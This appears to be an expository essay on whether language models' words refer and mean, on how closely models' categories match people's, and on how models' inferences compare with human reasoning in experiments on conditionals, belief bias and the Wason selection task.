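The aardvark example shows that the chain breaks when a speaker intends to use the name for something else. It doesn't show that the chain breaks whenever there is no intention at all, which is the claim the objection depends on. But a word's history alone can't be enough for it to refer. A parrot that picks up the word "Peano" from a logician has got it from the right community, and hardly anyone would claim that the parrot refers to Peano.

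Unlike the parrot, Luke will change how he uses a word when someone who knows better corrects him. Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech but still refer to beeches by "beech" because they defer to people who can. If an expert tells them that a tree is an elm, they stop calling it a beech. Models also often change how they use a word after a correction in conversation, and further training can make the change permanent. If deferring to others is just being disposed to adjust in this way, models have at least part of that disposition. If it also requires a further mental state, we don't yet know whether models defer.

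Mandelkern and Linzen report that Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that externalism allows a chatbot's words to refer, but not those of a bare language model. The doubt about bare models, Grindrod explains, is that predicting missing words is a task about how words relate to each other, so it gives a model's states no function that concerns the world. A medical chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care, by contrast, has to keep track of whether the patient has a rash, so one of its states can have the function of representing a rash. By using the word as its patients and their doctors do, the chatbot could share their concept of a rash even though it has no skin. According to Grindrod, Butlin has since modified his view.

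Most people now use models that have had further training, which might supply the missing function. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggested in 2023 that rewarding a model for true answers gives it the function of matching the world. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal step could give a model's words meaning, when GPT-3 already wrote impressively without it. But a brief step can matter a lot to reference, as a naming ceremony does in Kripke's account. The step is also less marginal now that developers train models extensively on problems with checkable answers.

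Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think that existing externalist theories are too closely tailored to humans. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that rates loan applicants. Kripke's account doesn't apply to it as it stands, because nobody held a naming ceremony for its output "high risk" and the program has no intention to use the term as its programmers do. They propose that training plays the same role, connecting the output with the property of being high risk. Programmers label past borrowers as high or low risk, and the training procedure adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels.

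It can be unclear exactly what an output means. Suppose a programmer mistakenly labels three borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk although they repaid their loans. The output might then mean "high risk" or "high risk or one of A, B and C". Cappelen and Dever would choose whichever theory of reference gives the system's users the most knowledge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use almost the same rule to choose an ersatz meaning, but they see no reason why an interpretation that benefits us should be what the output really means. They have a point, because the rule is a sensible way to choose between interpretations once we know that an output means something, but it can't show that the output does. To show that, Cappelen and Dever have to rely on the training history.

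### What follows from the words

Perhaps words can mean something without referring at all. On conceptual role theories, a word's meaning is the part it plays in inference. The standard example is "and". Someone means conjunction by "and" if they are disposed to infer "A and B" from "A" and "B", and to infer either one from "A and B".

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the idea to models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). Models learn how words relate to each other, so if meaning consists of these relations, a model can recover much of it from text alone. Logical words are the easiest case because they don't refer to objects.

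Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that even "and" is empty when a model outputs it. The rules for "and" concern truth only if what replaces A and B can be true or false. An AND-gate, an electronic component that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high, has the same structure, but it doesn't have to represent conjunction. If high voltage stands for "false" instead of "true", the same gate computes "or", so the structure doesn't settle the interpretation. But the reply depends on their earlier argument about intentions. If a model's "Herons wade" expresses nothing, its "and" has nothing to join. Someone who rejects that argument has no new reason to think that "and" is empty.

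Another objection applies to people as much as to machines. Ann believes that herons nest in her village and Ben doesn't, so Ann draws inferences about herons that Ben wouldn't. If every inference counts towards the meaning of a word, they mean different things by "heron". Rapaport (2003) recounts in *What Did You Mean by That?* that Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that, if so, no two people would ever mean the same thing by what they say, and nobody could ever change their mind.

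Rapaport defends a theory of this kind and accepts that no two people mean exactly the same thing. He thinks we almost never understand each other perfectly but almost always come close. Small misunderstandings do no harm, and people can reduce larger ones by asking each other what they meant, much as children do when they learn their first language. He calls this negotiation and allows that computers can take part as well as people, provided the parties sort out the problem by talking rather than by reprogramming each other.

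This answer works for sharing an inference. Ann and Ben can both reason from "Every heron is a wader" and "Every wader is a bird", because their disagreement about nests doesn't affect the argument. A person can also ask a model which kind of bat it is writing about and check its later sentences against the answer. But negotiation compares words only with other words. Before chemistry, an Earth speaker and a Twin Earth speaker could have discussed "water" over the telephone for years without finding out that they were talking about different liquids.

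#### The ambiguity barrier

In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) uses this kind of case to argue that models understand nothing. He treats a language as a one-to-one mapping L from a set of concepts K to a set of words W, with an inverse mapping that a listener uses to get from words back to concepts. He adds a table of probabilities Pᵢⱼ, which gives the chance that word i comes next in context j. People learn all of these, while a model is given the words and learns only the probabilities.

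Suppose a second community lives in a very different world, and its concepts, K′, have nothing in common with K. Nissani argues that K′ could be the same size as K and have approximately the same table of probabilities. The second community could even use the same words, since the pairing of sounds or marks with concepts is arbitrary. The words and probabilities a model has learned would then not determine whether a given word stands for a concept in K or one in K′.

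This is easy to picture for a tiny language. If all we had was a record that ran "dag, nok, dag, nok", the words could stand for day and night or for high tide and low tide. It is harder to believe for a whole language. Nissani relies on the principle that what exists is possible, but the existence of English shows only that its statistics are possible for speakers with our concepts, not for speakers whose concepts are all different. On his own account, the probabilities result partly from the concepts and how they are related, so we would expect concepts unrelated to ours to produce different probabilities.

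Putnam had a stronger argument that gets round this problem. His model-theoretic argument, in the version he gave in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), doesn't need a second community at all. It reinterprets the words of the first. Let π be any rearrangement of all the objects there are, so that each object x goes to exactly one object π(x) and no two go to the same one. Then change what the words refer to:

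- A name that referred to x now refers to π(x).
- A predicate that applied to x now applies to π(x), and to nothing else.

Suppose π swaps Gödel and Peano and leaves everything else alone. On the new interpretation, the name "Gödel" refers to Peano. But "proved that arithmetic is incomplete" now applies to Peano instead of Gödel, so "Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is still true. In general, "a is F" is true on the new interpretation exactly when it was true on the old one, because π is applied both to what the name refers to and to what the predicate applies to. Relations can be reinterpreted in the same way, and "not", "and", "every" and "some" work as before. So every sentence keeps its truth value and every valid inference remains valid, even though the words refer to different things.

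This proof supports Nissani's claim that word statistics can't determine what words refer to, since reinterpreting the words doesn't change how often anyone uses them. But the same proof shows that the sentences we accept, and the inferences we draw from them, don't determine what our words refer to either.

The natural reply is that people have more than sentences to connect their words to things. We see herons, and herons cause us to say "heron". Putnam answered that "'Heron' refers to the birds that cause us to say 'heron'" is just another sentence, and that we can reinterpret "cause" along with every other word. David Lewis objected in 1984 that, on a causal theory of reference, the causal links themselves fix what a word refers to, whether or not anyone describes them.

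If Lewis is right, causal links can rule out the strange interpretations for people. They might do the same for models, because a model's training text is also causally linked to herons, through the people who saw them and wrote about them. If Putnam is right, causal links don't rule out the strange interpretations for anyone. Either way, the argument from ambiguity gives no reason to think that people's words refer and models' words don't.

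Our links with herons are more direct than those of a model trained only on text. (Many current models also learn from images.) But no one alive has met Peano, and our links with him run through books and other people, just as a model's do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a similar thought experiment, and externalists can answer it in the same way. They imagine a language called English*, which has the same grammar as English but a very different interpretation. If the word statistics were the same, a model trained on English* would end up with the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English. They take this to show that a model isn't sensitive to meaning. An externalist would say the two models are like the speakers on Earth and Twin Earth. They are the same inside, but their words refer to different things because they learned from different communities.

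Nissani could still argue that models don't understand words, perhaps because understanding a word takes an inner concept as well as a word with the right history, and models lack the concept. But that argument depends on models lacking concepts, and he assumes that training never produces any. Grindrod gives some reason to doubt this. Even the older word-embedding models placed "king" and "queen" in roughly the same relation to each other as "man" and "woman", although nobody had labeled the words by gender. This shows that a system can learn features of meaning that its training text never marks, though not what, if anything, those features are about.

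### Taking part in a practice

Ludwig Wittgenstein opened his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) by questioning the idea that words get their meaning by standing for things. He described a builder who calls out "Slab!" and an assistant who brings a slab. To know what "slab" means in this exchange is to know how to use the word and respond to it. Wittgenstein called such activities, together with the words that belong to them, language games. Giving orders, telling jokes and reporting an event are all examples. People learn them by joining in and having others correct their mistakes.

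On this account, a model has access to only part of what gives words their use. Its training text records what people wrote but mostly leaves out the objects and actions that went with the words. As Grindrod notes, Wittgenstein's idea of use included what people do as well as what they say, so a collection of texts is an impoverished record of it.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that the problem is more fundamental than missing information. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something means taking on a commitment. Other people can challenge the claim and ask for reasons, and a speaker who can't give any loses the right to make it. Fenoglio finds that when people communicate with models, only the people do any of this. They alone decide whether an output is correct and are accountable for it, and it counts as a reason or as evidence only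 if they treat it that way. If a lawyer files a brief citing a case that a model made up, the court can punish the lawyer but can't hold the model accountable.

He argues that better models wouldn't change this, because taking part in a practice means holding a position among others who can challenge and sanction the participant, not having an ability. No test of behaviour could show that a model holds that position.

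No evidence about a model's behaviour could count against the theory, which may seem suspicious. Fenoglio replies that this is deliberate, because no fact about an isolated system determines whether it has such a position. That is reasonable for some kinds of standing, since being good at judging doesn't make someone a judge. But it means his conclusion depends as much on present arrangements as on the nature of models, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the position it now lacks.

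His account also affects what the words mean less than it first seems to. If a model outputs "Herons are mammals", readers will call it false by the same standard they would apply to a person who said it. The word "heron" still has its ordinary use in the practice, whoever or whatever produced the sentence. So a person can use the shared rules to judge whether a model's argument is valid.

The account does threaten agreement in rule, which requires both reasoners to be answerable to the same standard. If Fenoglio is right, a model's argument can meet the standard or fall short of it, but the model itself isn't answerable to anything. Young children are a difficult case for him. Adults correct a toddler who calls a heron a duck long before they expect the toddler to defend a claim, and it would be strange to conclude that the toddler's words mean nothing until then. A defender of Fenoglio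 could reply that the toddler is becoming someone who gives reasons and answers for mistakes, while correcting a model is more like adjusting an instrument.

Taking part in the language game of Wittgenstein's builders requires less than making an assertion does on Brandom's account. Many models now operate other software as well as produce text. When a user types "Delete the second draft" and the model deletes the right file, it is doing something close to what the builder's assistant does. If it deletes the wrong file, it can often recognise the error and restore the draft, but the user, not the model, still has to explain to a colleague where the work went.

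## How closely models' categories match people's

Two people can use "dog", "wolf" and "goldfish" for the same animals but group them differently, and so draw different conclusions from the same fact. Ann puts the dog with the wolf because they are closely related. Ben, who is thinking about pets, puts the dog with the goldfish. If both then learn that dogs can carry a new parasite, Ann will worry about wolves and Ben will worry about his goldfish.

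### Measuring how someone groups things

Psychologists often measure how people group things with the odd-one-out task, in which they show someone three objects and ask which is least like the other two. Given a dog, a wolf and a goldfish, Ann picks the goldfish, which means she judges the dog and the wolf to be the most similar pair. Someone who guesses at random will agree with her a third of the time.

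The third object affects how people see the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. They go together if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. Instructions matter too. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, different groups of people judged the same 190 objects by how they look, what they are for, or where one would find them. So an odd-one-out score measures similarity in some respect, and Ann and Ben may differ only in the respect they chose.

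Since people disagree, no model can match everyone. Suppose 65 people in 100 pick the goldfish, 30 pick the wolf and 5 pick the dog. A model that has to give one answer does best by picking the goldfish, and still matches only 65 of them. The average of this limit over many triplets is called the noise ceiling. For THINGS, a standard collection of 1,854 everyday objects, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts the ceiling at about 68%. A model that matched individual people's choices 60% of the time would therefore be only about 8 percentage points below the best possible score.

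Researchers can ask a chatbot directly which of three images is the odd one out. If a network can't answer questions, they infer its choice from its activations, as *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes. The activations for each image form a vector, and researchers calculate the dot product of each pair of vectors. The two images with the largest dot product count as the most similar, and the third is the odd one out.

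Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares whole patterns of similarity. A network might have thousands of activations for each object, while a person gives ratings from 1 to 10. Nobody can compare those numbers directly, but each system puts the pairs of objects in some order, from most to least similar, and researchers can compare the orders. Four objects make six pairs. Suppose a person and a model rank them like this:

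| Pair | Person's rank | Model's rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| goldfish, shark | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| dog, goldfish | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| wolf, shark | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| dog, shark | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| wolf, goldfish | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8. With n pairs and no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.77

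A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. The biggest disagreement is about the dog and the goldfish, which the person seems to have grouped as pets. A random ordering of six pairs would score at least 0.77 about one time in twenty, so real studies use many more objects, and 48 objects make 1,128 pairs.

The table gives each pair a single number, so it treats a dog's similarity to a wolf as the same as a wolf's similarity to a dog. Amos Tversky objected to this in 1977, because people's judgements are asymmetric and depend on context. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can match people's judgements very well if researchers reweight the dimensions for each context, according to *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026). Ben's grouping would then come from a heavy weight on "lives in a house".

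### Objects and their dimensions

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared people with two models on the THINGS objects. They used 4.7 million of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets of these objects. More than 12,000 people had judged photographs. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early Google model, also judged photographs, while GPT-3.5 got only names and short definitions.

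From each set of choices, Du and colleagues calculated every object's weight on 66 dimensions, which they then named by looking at the objects with the highest weights. An almond, for example, has a high weight on the dimension they called "food-related". Of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions, 31 had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. Dimensions for animals, food and technology appeared in all three sets. The human set also had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, which the models lacked. It had none for livestock or headwear, which the models did have, although people know both categories.

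In the study, the 66 numbers predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's choices, 63.4% of Gemini's and 64.1% of people's, against ceilings of 65.1%, 73.8% and 67.2%. Each figure measures how well a system's own choices could be predicted, so the figures show that each system groups objects in a fairly orderly way, but not how often the models agreed with people.

*Human and machine perception of material similarities*, a conference abstract, does report agreement between GPT-4o and a group of 18 people. The study used 32 images of one shape in different materials, arranged in 1,193 triplets. GPT-4o and the group made similar choices on 47% of the triplets, compared with 33% expected by chance. How poor this result is depends on how often the 18 people would have agreed with each other.

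Some of the mismatch on colour and shape probably comes from the models' input. A dictionary definition of a fire engine might not mention that it is red, and a person who had read only the definition might ignore colour too. Du and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 came closer to people when it was given descriptions of the particular photographs. But missing input can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini was given the photographs themselves and still had no dimension for red or black. Both models are now several generations old.

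Agreement can also depend on whether researchers compare single judgements or the pattern they form. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared people and models on sentences that included sarcasm and Gen Z slang. The models' ratings were fairly close to people's, and GPT-4's were the closest. The researchers also used representational similarity analysis to test whether models and people found the same sentences alike. Those correlations were substantially lower, and they stayed below the correlations between one group of people and another.

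### Boundaries and typical members

Most people think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models share such judgments of typicality as well as people's boundaries between categories. They used data from classic experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated how well 1,049 items fit 34 categories such as furniture and fruit.

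Shani and colleagues took vectors for the items from more than 40 models and sorted them with k-means, which forms a set number of groups and keeps each item close to the centre of its group. They compared these groups with the human categories, using a score that is 0 for chance overlap and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

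The match within categories was much weaker. If a model's vectors reflect typicality, the vector for "robin" should be closer to the one for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" is. The rank correlation between an item's closeness to its category name and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and detail. Putting things in broad groups saves information but ignores differences between members. They score a grouping C of a set of items X by adding two costs:

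L = I(X; C) + β × D

The first term, I(X; C), is the number of bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight animals, it is 0 bits if they are all in one group, 1 bit if they are in two groups of four, and 3 bits if each is on its own. The second term, D, is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, which grows as groups become more mixed. The weight β, which sets how much D counts, was 1 in the study. The models' groups had a lower, and therefore better, total than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail because it helps them reason flexibly.

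But the comparison favours the models' groups, because k-means is designed to make the distances in D small, and people didn't form the category "furniture" to minimise distances between a network's vectors. Some of the models' advantage must come from k-means, so the result is weak evidence that people and models have different aims.

The typicality result is also narrow. Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' vectors, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and they didn't ask any model which bird is more typical. Asking can give a very different result. When Du and colleagues asked the open model Qwen2-VL to judge similarity, its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, compared with 0.42 for the angles between its vectors. (For Llama 3.1, the two methods gave almost the same result.) A model might therefore judge typicality well even if the closeness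 of its vectors doesn't reflect it.

An earlier paper, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), found that people's concepts have much the same structure whether they list features, rate the similarity of pairs or pick the odd one out, but that the structure of a model's concepts depends more on the task. Similarities based on a model's feature lists accounted for 89% of the variance in people's ratings of pairs, while those based on its odd-one-out choices accounted for 69%.

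### Whether models converge on one picture of the world

Models and people might end up with similar groupings because some groupings fit the world better than others. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar explanation for neural networks. A photograph of a dog and a caption about it come from the same dog, so a network that learns to predict either kind of data has to capture some of the world behind it. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer ways of representing the world will work for all of them. The paper concludes that networks trained separately, even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

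The main measure of similarity between two models was the overlap between their nearest neighbours. Suppose the three images closest to a dog in a vision model show a wolf, a fox and a cat, and the three captions closest to "dog" in a language model are about a wolf, a cat and a horse. Two of the three neighbours match, so the overlap is 2/3. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more visual tasks overlapped more with each other. On images and captions from Wikipedia, better language models overlapped more with vision models, even though most of these vision models were trained without text.

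Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that a model's size alone can raise such scores.

- Width: larger networks have longer vectors. If a vector has many more numbers than there are items to compare, some measures find similarity between completely unrelated networks.
- Depth: researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance results will usually be higher than the best of 144.

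To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each image was paired with a random caption, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layer. Many shuffles show how high a score can get by chance. They set a threshold τ that chance results exceed at most 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

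Here s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. If s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the calibrated score is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. It is much lower than the raw score because chance alone could produce a score of 0.4.

Centred kernel alignment is a common global measure that compares all the similarities at once. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it rose steadily with the language model's ability before calibration, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45. The correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the overlap expected by chance is only 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the networks are.

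The more capable models increasingly agreed on which items are close together, but not on how close they are, even among near neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, since Aristotle wrote about relations between things. They say it refines the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it. Two networks that agreed on every distance would also agree on neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances.

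Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbours, so the correction leaves most of their data intact but weakens their conclusion. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, make the same diagnosis. They rank the possible standards of agreement by strength and find that the Platonic claim requires the strongest, while its evidence meets one of the weakest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the comparison between global and local measures had mixed up scale with the difference between relations and distances. It tests relations and distances separately at both scales, and its subtitle, "Structure over Geometry", favours relations.

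Some critics think the hypothesis has a problem that no measurement can fix. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations can't converge to reality, because reality isn't a representation. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), similar structure doesn't settle what two networks represent. The example of the mislabelled borrowers raised a related problem for the imaginary program SmartCredit.

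Models could converge perfectly with each other and still group things differently from people. There is some separate evidence that their groupings match people's. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgements have much the same structure for images as for language, and that models based on language models accounted for this structure best. But language models learn from text in which people describe the world using their own categories, so a match could come from that text, whether or not anything in the world makes those categories better than others.

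### What a shared grouping supports

If a vet discovers an enzyme in dogs, most people would expect to find it in wolves sooner than in goldfish. A model that also places wolves near dogs has a basis for the same guess, so agreement about neighbours supports at least some shared generalisations. But it doesn't settle how far to generalise. One reasoner might expect the enzyme only in wolves and foxes, and another in all mammals, even if both rank the animals in the same order by similarity to dogs. How far they generalise depends partly on how similar the animals are, and Gröger and colleagues found no agreement between networks on distances.

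Deduction depends on categories in a different way. In shape and habitat, a whale is more like a shark than like a cow. Two reasoners could agree about this, and about every other comparison between animals, even if one counted whales as mammals and the other counted them as fish. The first would infer that whales feed their young on milk and the second would infer that they have gills, so the word "whale" has a different conceptual role for each.

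Two people who disagree about how typical a penguin is of a bird can still share a deduction about penguins, just as Ann and Ben could share one about herons despite disagreeing about nests. So even if models have a poor sense of typicality, they could still share deductions with people.

Deduction depends more on whether a model separates category membership from looser associations. "Dog" is linked to both "animal" and "bone", but only the first link supports the inference that whatever is true of every animal is true of dogs. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) compared networks of associations, definitions and category relations in people and models. In people, the three networks had distinct structures that the researchers couldn't easily merge. In some models, category relations seemed weak, and associations often took their place. That could lead to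 faulty deductions, but the study examined links between words and didn't have the models draw conclusions from stated premises. A model that confuses the two kinds of link might still reason correctly when given the premise "Every dog is an animal".

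## How models' inferences compare with people's in experiments

People and models given the same premises sometimes draw different conclusions because they understand an ordinary word differently. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) found this with "if" when they compared 313 people with 25 models on conditionals (sentences of the form "if p, then q") in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish.

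In one trial, participants learned that nobody had mowed the lawn and that Mary had said "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". They had to say whether Paul got the money, going by Mary's words. In another, John wasn't hungry, and Mary said "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". Participants had to say whether there was any pizza.

### Three readings of "if"

Logic textbooks usually treat "if p, then q" as the material conditional, written p → q, which is false only when p is true and q is false. The biconditional, p ↔ q or "p if and only if q", is stronger because it is true only when p and q are both true or both false.

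| Paul mows the lawn (p) | Paul gets the money (q) | p → q | p ↔ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true |
| yes | no | false | false |
| no | yes | true | false |
| no | no | true | true |

Paul didn't mow the lawn, so only the last two rows are possible. The material conditional is true in both, so it leaves open whether he got the money. (He might have earned it by cooking dinner.) Of the two rows, the biconditional is true only in the last, so on that reading he didn't get the money.

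Most people hear Mary's promise as the biconditional because they expect her to have mentioned cooking dinner if that would also earn Paul the money. This is a pragmatic inference, a conclusion drawn from what a speaker evidently meant beyond the literal meaning of her words. The pizza sentence invites a different pragmatic inference. John's hunger doesn't affect what is in the oven, so a listener can take Mary to mean that there is pizza, and that she mentions hunger only because John would want to know about the pizza if he were hungry. Linguists call such sentences biscuit conditionals, after an example by the philosopher J. L. Austin.

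People gave the "only if" reading of sentences like the lawn one more than 88% of the time, and the biscuit reading of sentences like the pizza one 57% of the time. Models hardly ever gave the biscuit reading. Most of them followed one of two patterns:

- Eight models, including Llama 3.3 and Grok 4 Fast, read every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97% of the lawn-type questions but only 17% of the pizza-type ones.
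- Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the truth table of the material conditional.

Morosi and colleagues conclude that models interpret literal meaning accurately but don't reliably infer what a speaker means. This seems fair for the first group. Anyone who concludes that there is no pizza because John isn't hungry has misunderstood Mary, and the conclusion doesn't follow from her literal words either.

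The case against the second group is weaker. The expected answers were "no" for the lawn and "yes" for the pizza, so a model that said it couldn't tell from Mary's sentence would have been marked wrong on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11% on the lawn-type questions and 3% on the pizza-type ones. If it had answered only yes or no, those scores would mean it nearly always said that Paul got paid for a lawn he hadn't mowed and that the oven was empty. It seems much more likely that it said it couldn't tell, which is the right answer if the question is what follows from Mary's sentence.

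The researchers also sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined before scoring them, but sorted the models' answers only into true and false. A model's answer therefore couldn't be classed as undetermined, which is the answer the truth table supports. The researchers excluded people who got more than three of nine filler questions wrong, but kept DistilBERT, a small older model that gave no expected answers in the critical trials.

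Still, many people switched between readings to suit the sentence, and the two main groups of models didn't. Even if each person always answered a given kind of sentence the same way, at least 45 in 100 must have given both expected answers, because 88 and 57 add up to 145, which is 45 more than 100. The tests took place in October and November 2025, so current models may do better.

People and models gave different verdicts because they started from different premises, so these results don't show that they use different rules of inference. Given "Paul gets the money if and only if he mows the lawn" and "Paul hasn't mowed the lawn", it follows that he doesn't get the money, and a model that keeps to truth tables should agree. Someone checking an argument with a model could avoid the problem by writing "only if" when they mean it.

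### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

In other experiments both sides understand the premises well enough but are distracted by what they know about the world. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give this example:

> All canines are cats.
> All canines are dogs.
> So some dogs are cats.

The conclusion is absurd, but the argument is valid as long as there are some canines. If both premises were true, any canine would be a dog and a cat. (Traditional logic takes "all canines" to imply that canines exist. Modern logic doesn't, so a modern logician would want that as an extra premise.)

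Many people reject valid arguments whose conclusions they don't believe and accept invalid ones whose conclusions they do, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found the same bias in models. For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, they wrote new syllogisms, so that models could not have seen them in training, and gave them to people and to five models of the time, including GPT-3.5. Both people and models were more accurate when belief and logic led to the same answer. The main effect in both was a tendency to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. For people and three of the models, the argument's validity affected answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable.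 The bias also depended on how difficult the task was. On problems as simple as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", people and models were nearly always right, and the researchers found no significant effect of belief on accuracy.

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the bias in ten newer models, using syllogisms about familiar categories such as dogs and labradors. They asked each model to judge validity either at once or after writing out its reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got these percentages right:

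| Argument | Conclusion | Answering at once | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | true | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| valid | false | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| invalid | true | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| invalid | false | 98.0% | 100.0% |

To get a single figure for belief bias, they took the average of two gaps. The first is how much better the model did on valid arguments when the conclusion was true, and the second is how much better it did on invalid arguments when the conclusion was false. For immediate answers, this is

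½ × [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8 percentage points

A score of 0 would mean that belief made no difference, and 100 would mean that it determined every answer. Written reasoning cut the score to under 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, a later model trained to write long chains of thought, the score fell from 21.3 points to 1.4. The disagreement between traditional and modern logic can't explain the gap in the immediate answers, because accuracy was almost perfect on arguments of the same forms with true conclusions.

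Researchers still treat belief bias as an open problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry to a shared test of 960 syllogisms. The organisers divide each system's accuracy by a penalty that grows with its belief bias.

People who show belief bias are breaking a rule they accept. The improvement with written reasoning is therefore better evidence of agreement in rule than the bias is evidence against it, since the model's answers move towards the standard that people also accept on reflection. (Whether the written steps are what brings about the improvement is a separate question.)

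### Which cards to turn over

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a harder puzzle in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule "If a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other"?

The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule. Turning over the 3 can't reveal a violation, since the rule allows any letter to go with a 3. Yet most people choose D and 3, and fewer than 10% typically find the right pair. Even academic mathematicians have scored below 50% on abstract versions.

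People do much better when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. They check the person with a beer and the 16-year-old. The logical form is the same, so something about the content must be helping.

Lampinen and colleagues found a similar advantage for realistic rules in models, though it was only marginally significant in two of the five models. The models were generally more accurate than the people, who did no better than chance overall. People who took longer did somewhat better, mainly on the realistic rules. Thinking longer may have helped them, much as written reasoning helps models, but the experimenters didn't assign people to think longer, and those who did may simply have been more careful or more able.

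More recent models are far better at the task but still do best with realistic rules. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 160 problems. Half used realistic rules about what someone must or must not do, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if blood is spilled, and half used arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. All nine models did better with the realistic rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 100% of the realistic problems right and 70% of the arbitrary ones, and Qwen3-32B got 99% and 60%.

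Abe and colleagues connect the gap to theories that people have special ways of reasoning about obligations. But their "must" rules also made practical sense, while their other rules paired things at random, so the models may have done better on the "must" rules mainly because those rules were more familiar. Content helped both people and models, but a model that solves 70% of the arbitrary problems often gives different answers from people who mostly fail them.

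#### What kind of mistake it is

Wason thought people chose D and 3 because they were looking for cases that confirm the rule. Jonathan Evans later proposed a different explanation, now called matching bias, in which people pick the cards the rule mentions and overlook the word "not". The two explanations predict different choices when the rule is changed to "If a card has a D on one side, it does not have a 3 on the other". Now the 3 could break the rule, so D and 3 is the correct choice. Someone looking for confirmation should avoid the 3 and pick the 7, while someone matching words should still choose D and 3, getting the right answer for a bad reason. People tend to choose D and 3, as matching bias predicts.

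Some models show the same pattern as people. On the "must" rules, gpt-oss-20b picked the card that could break the second half of the rule 92.5% of the time when the card matched the rule's wording, but only 47.5% of the time when it didn't. For Llama 3.3, the figures were 100% and 47.5%. This shared pattern is much more specific evidence of similarity to people than a low score would be.

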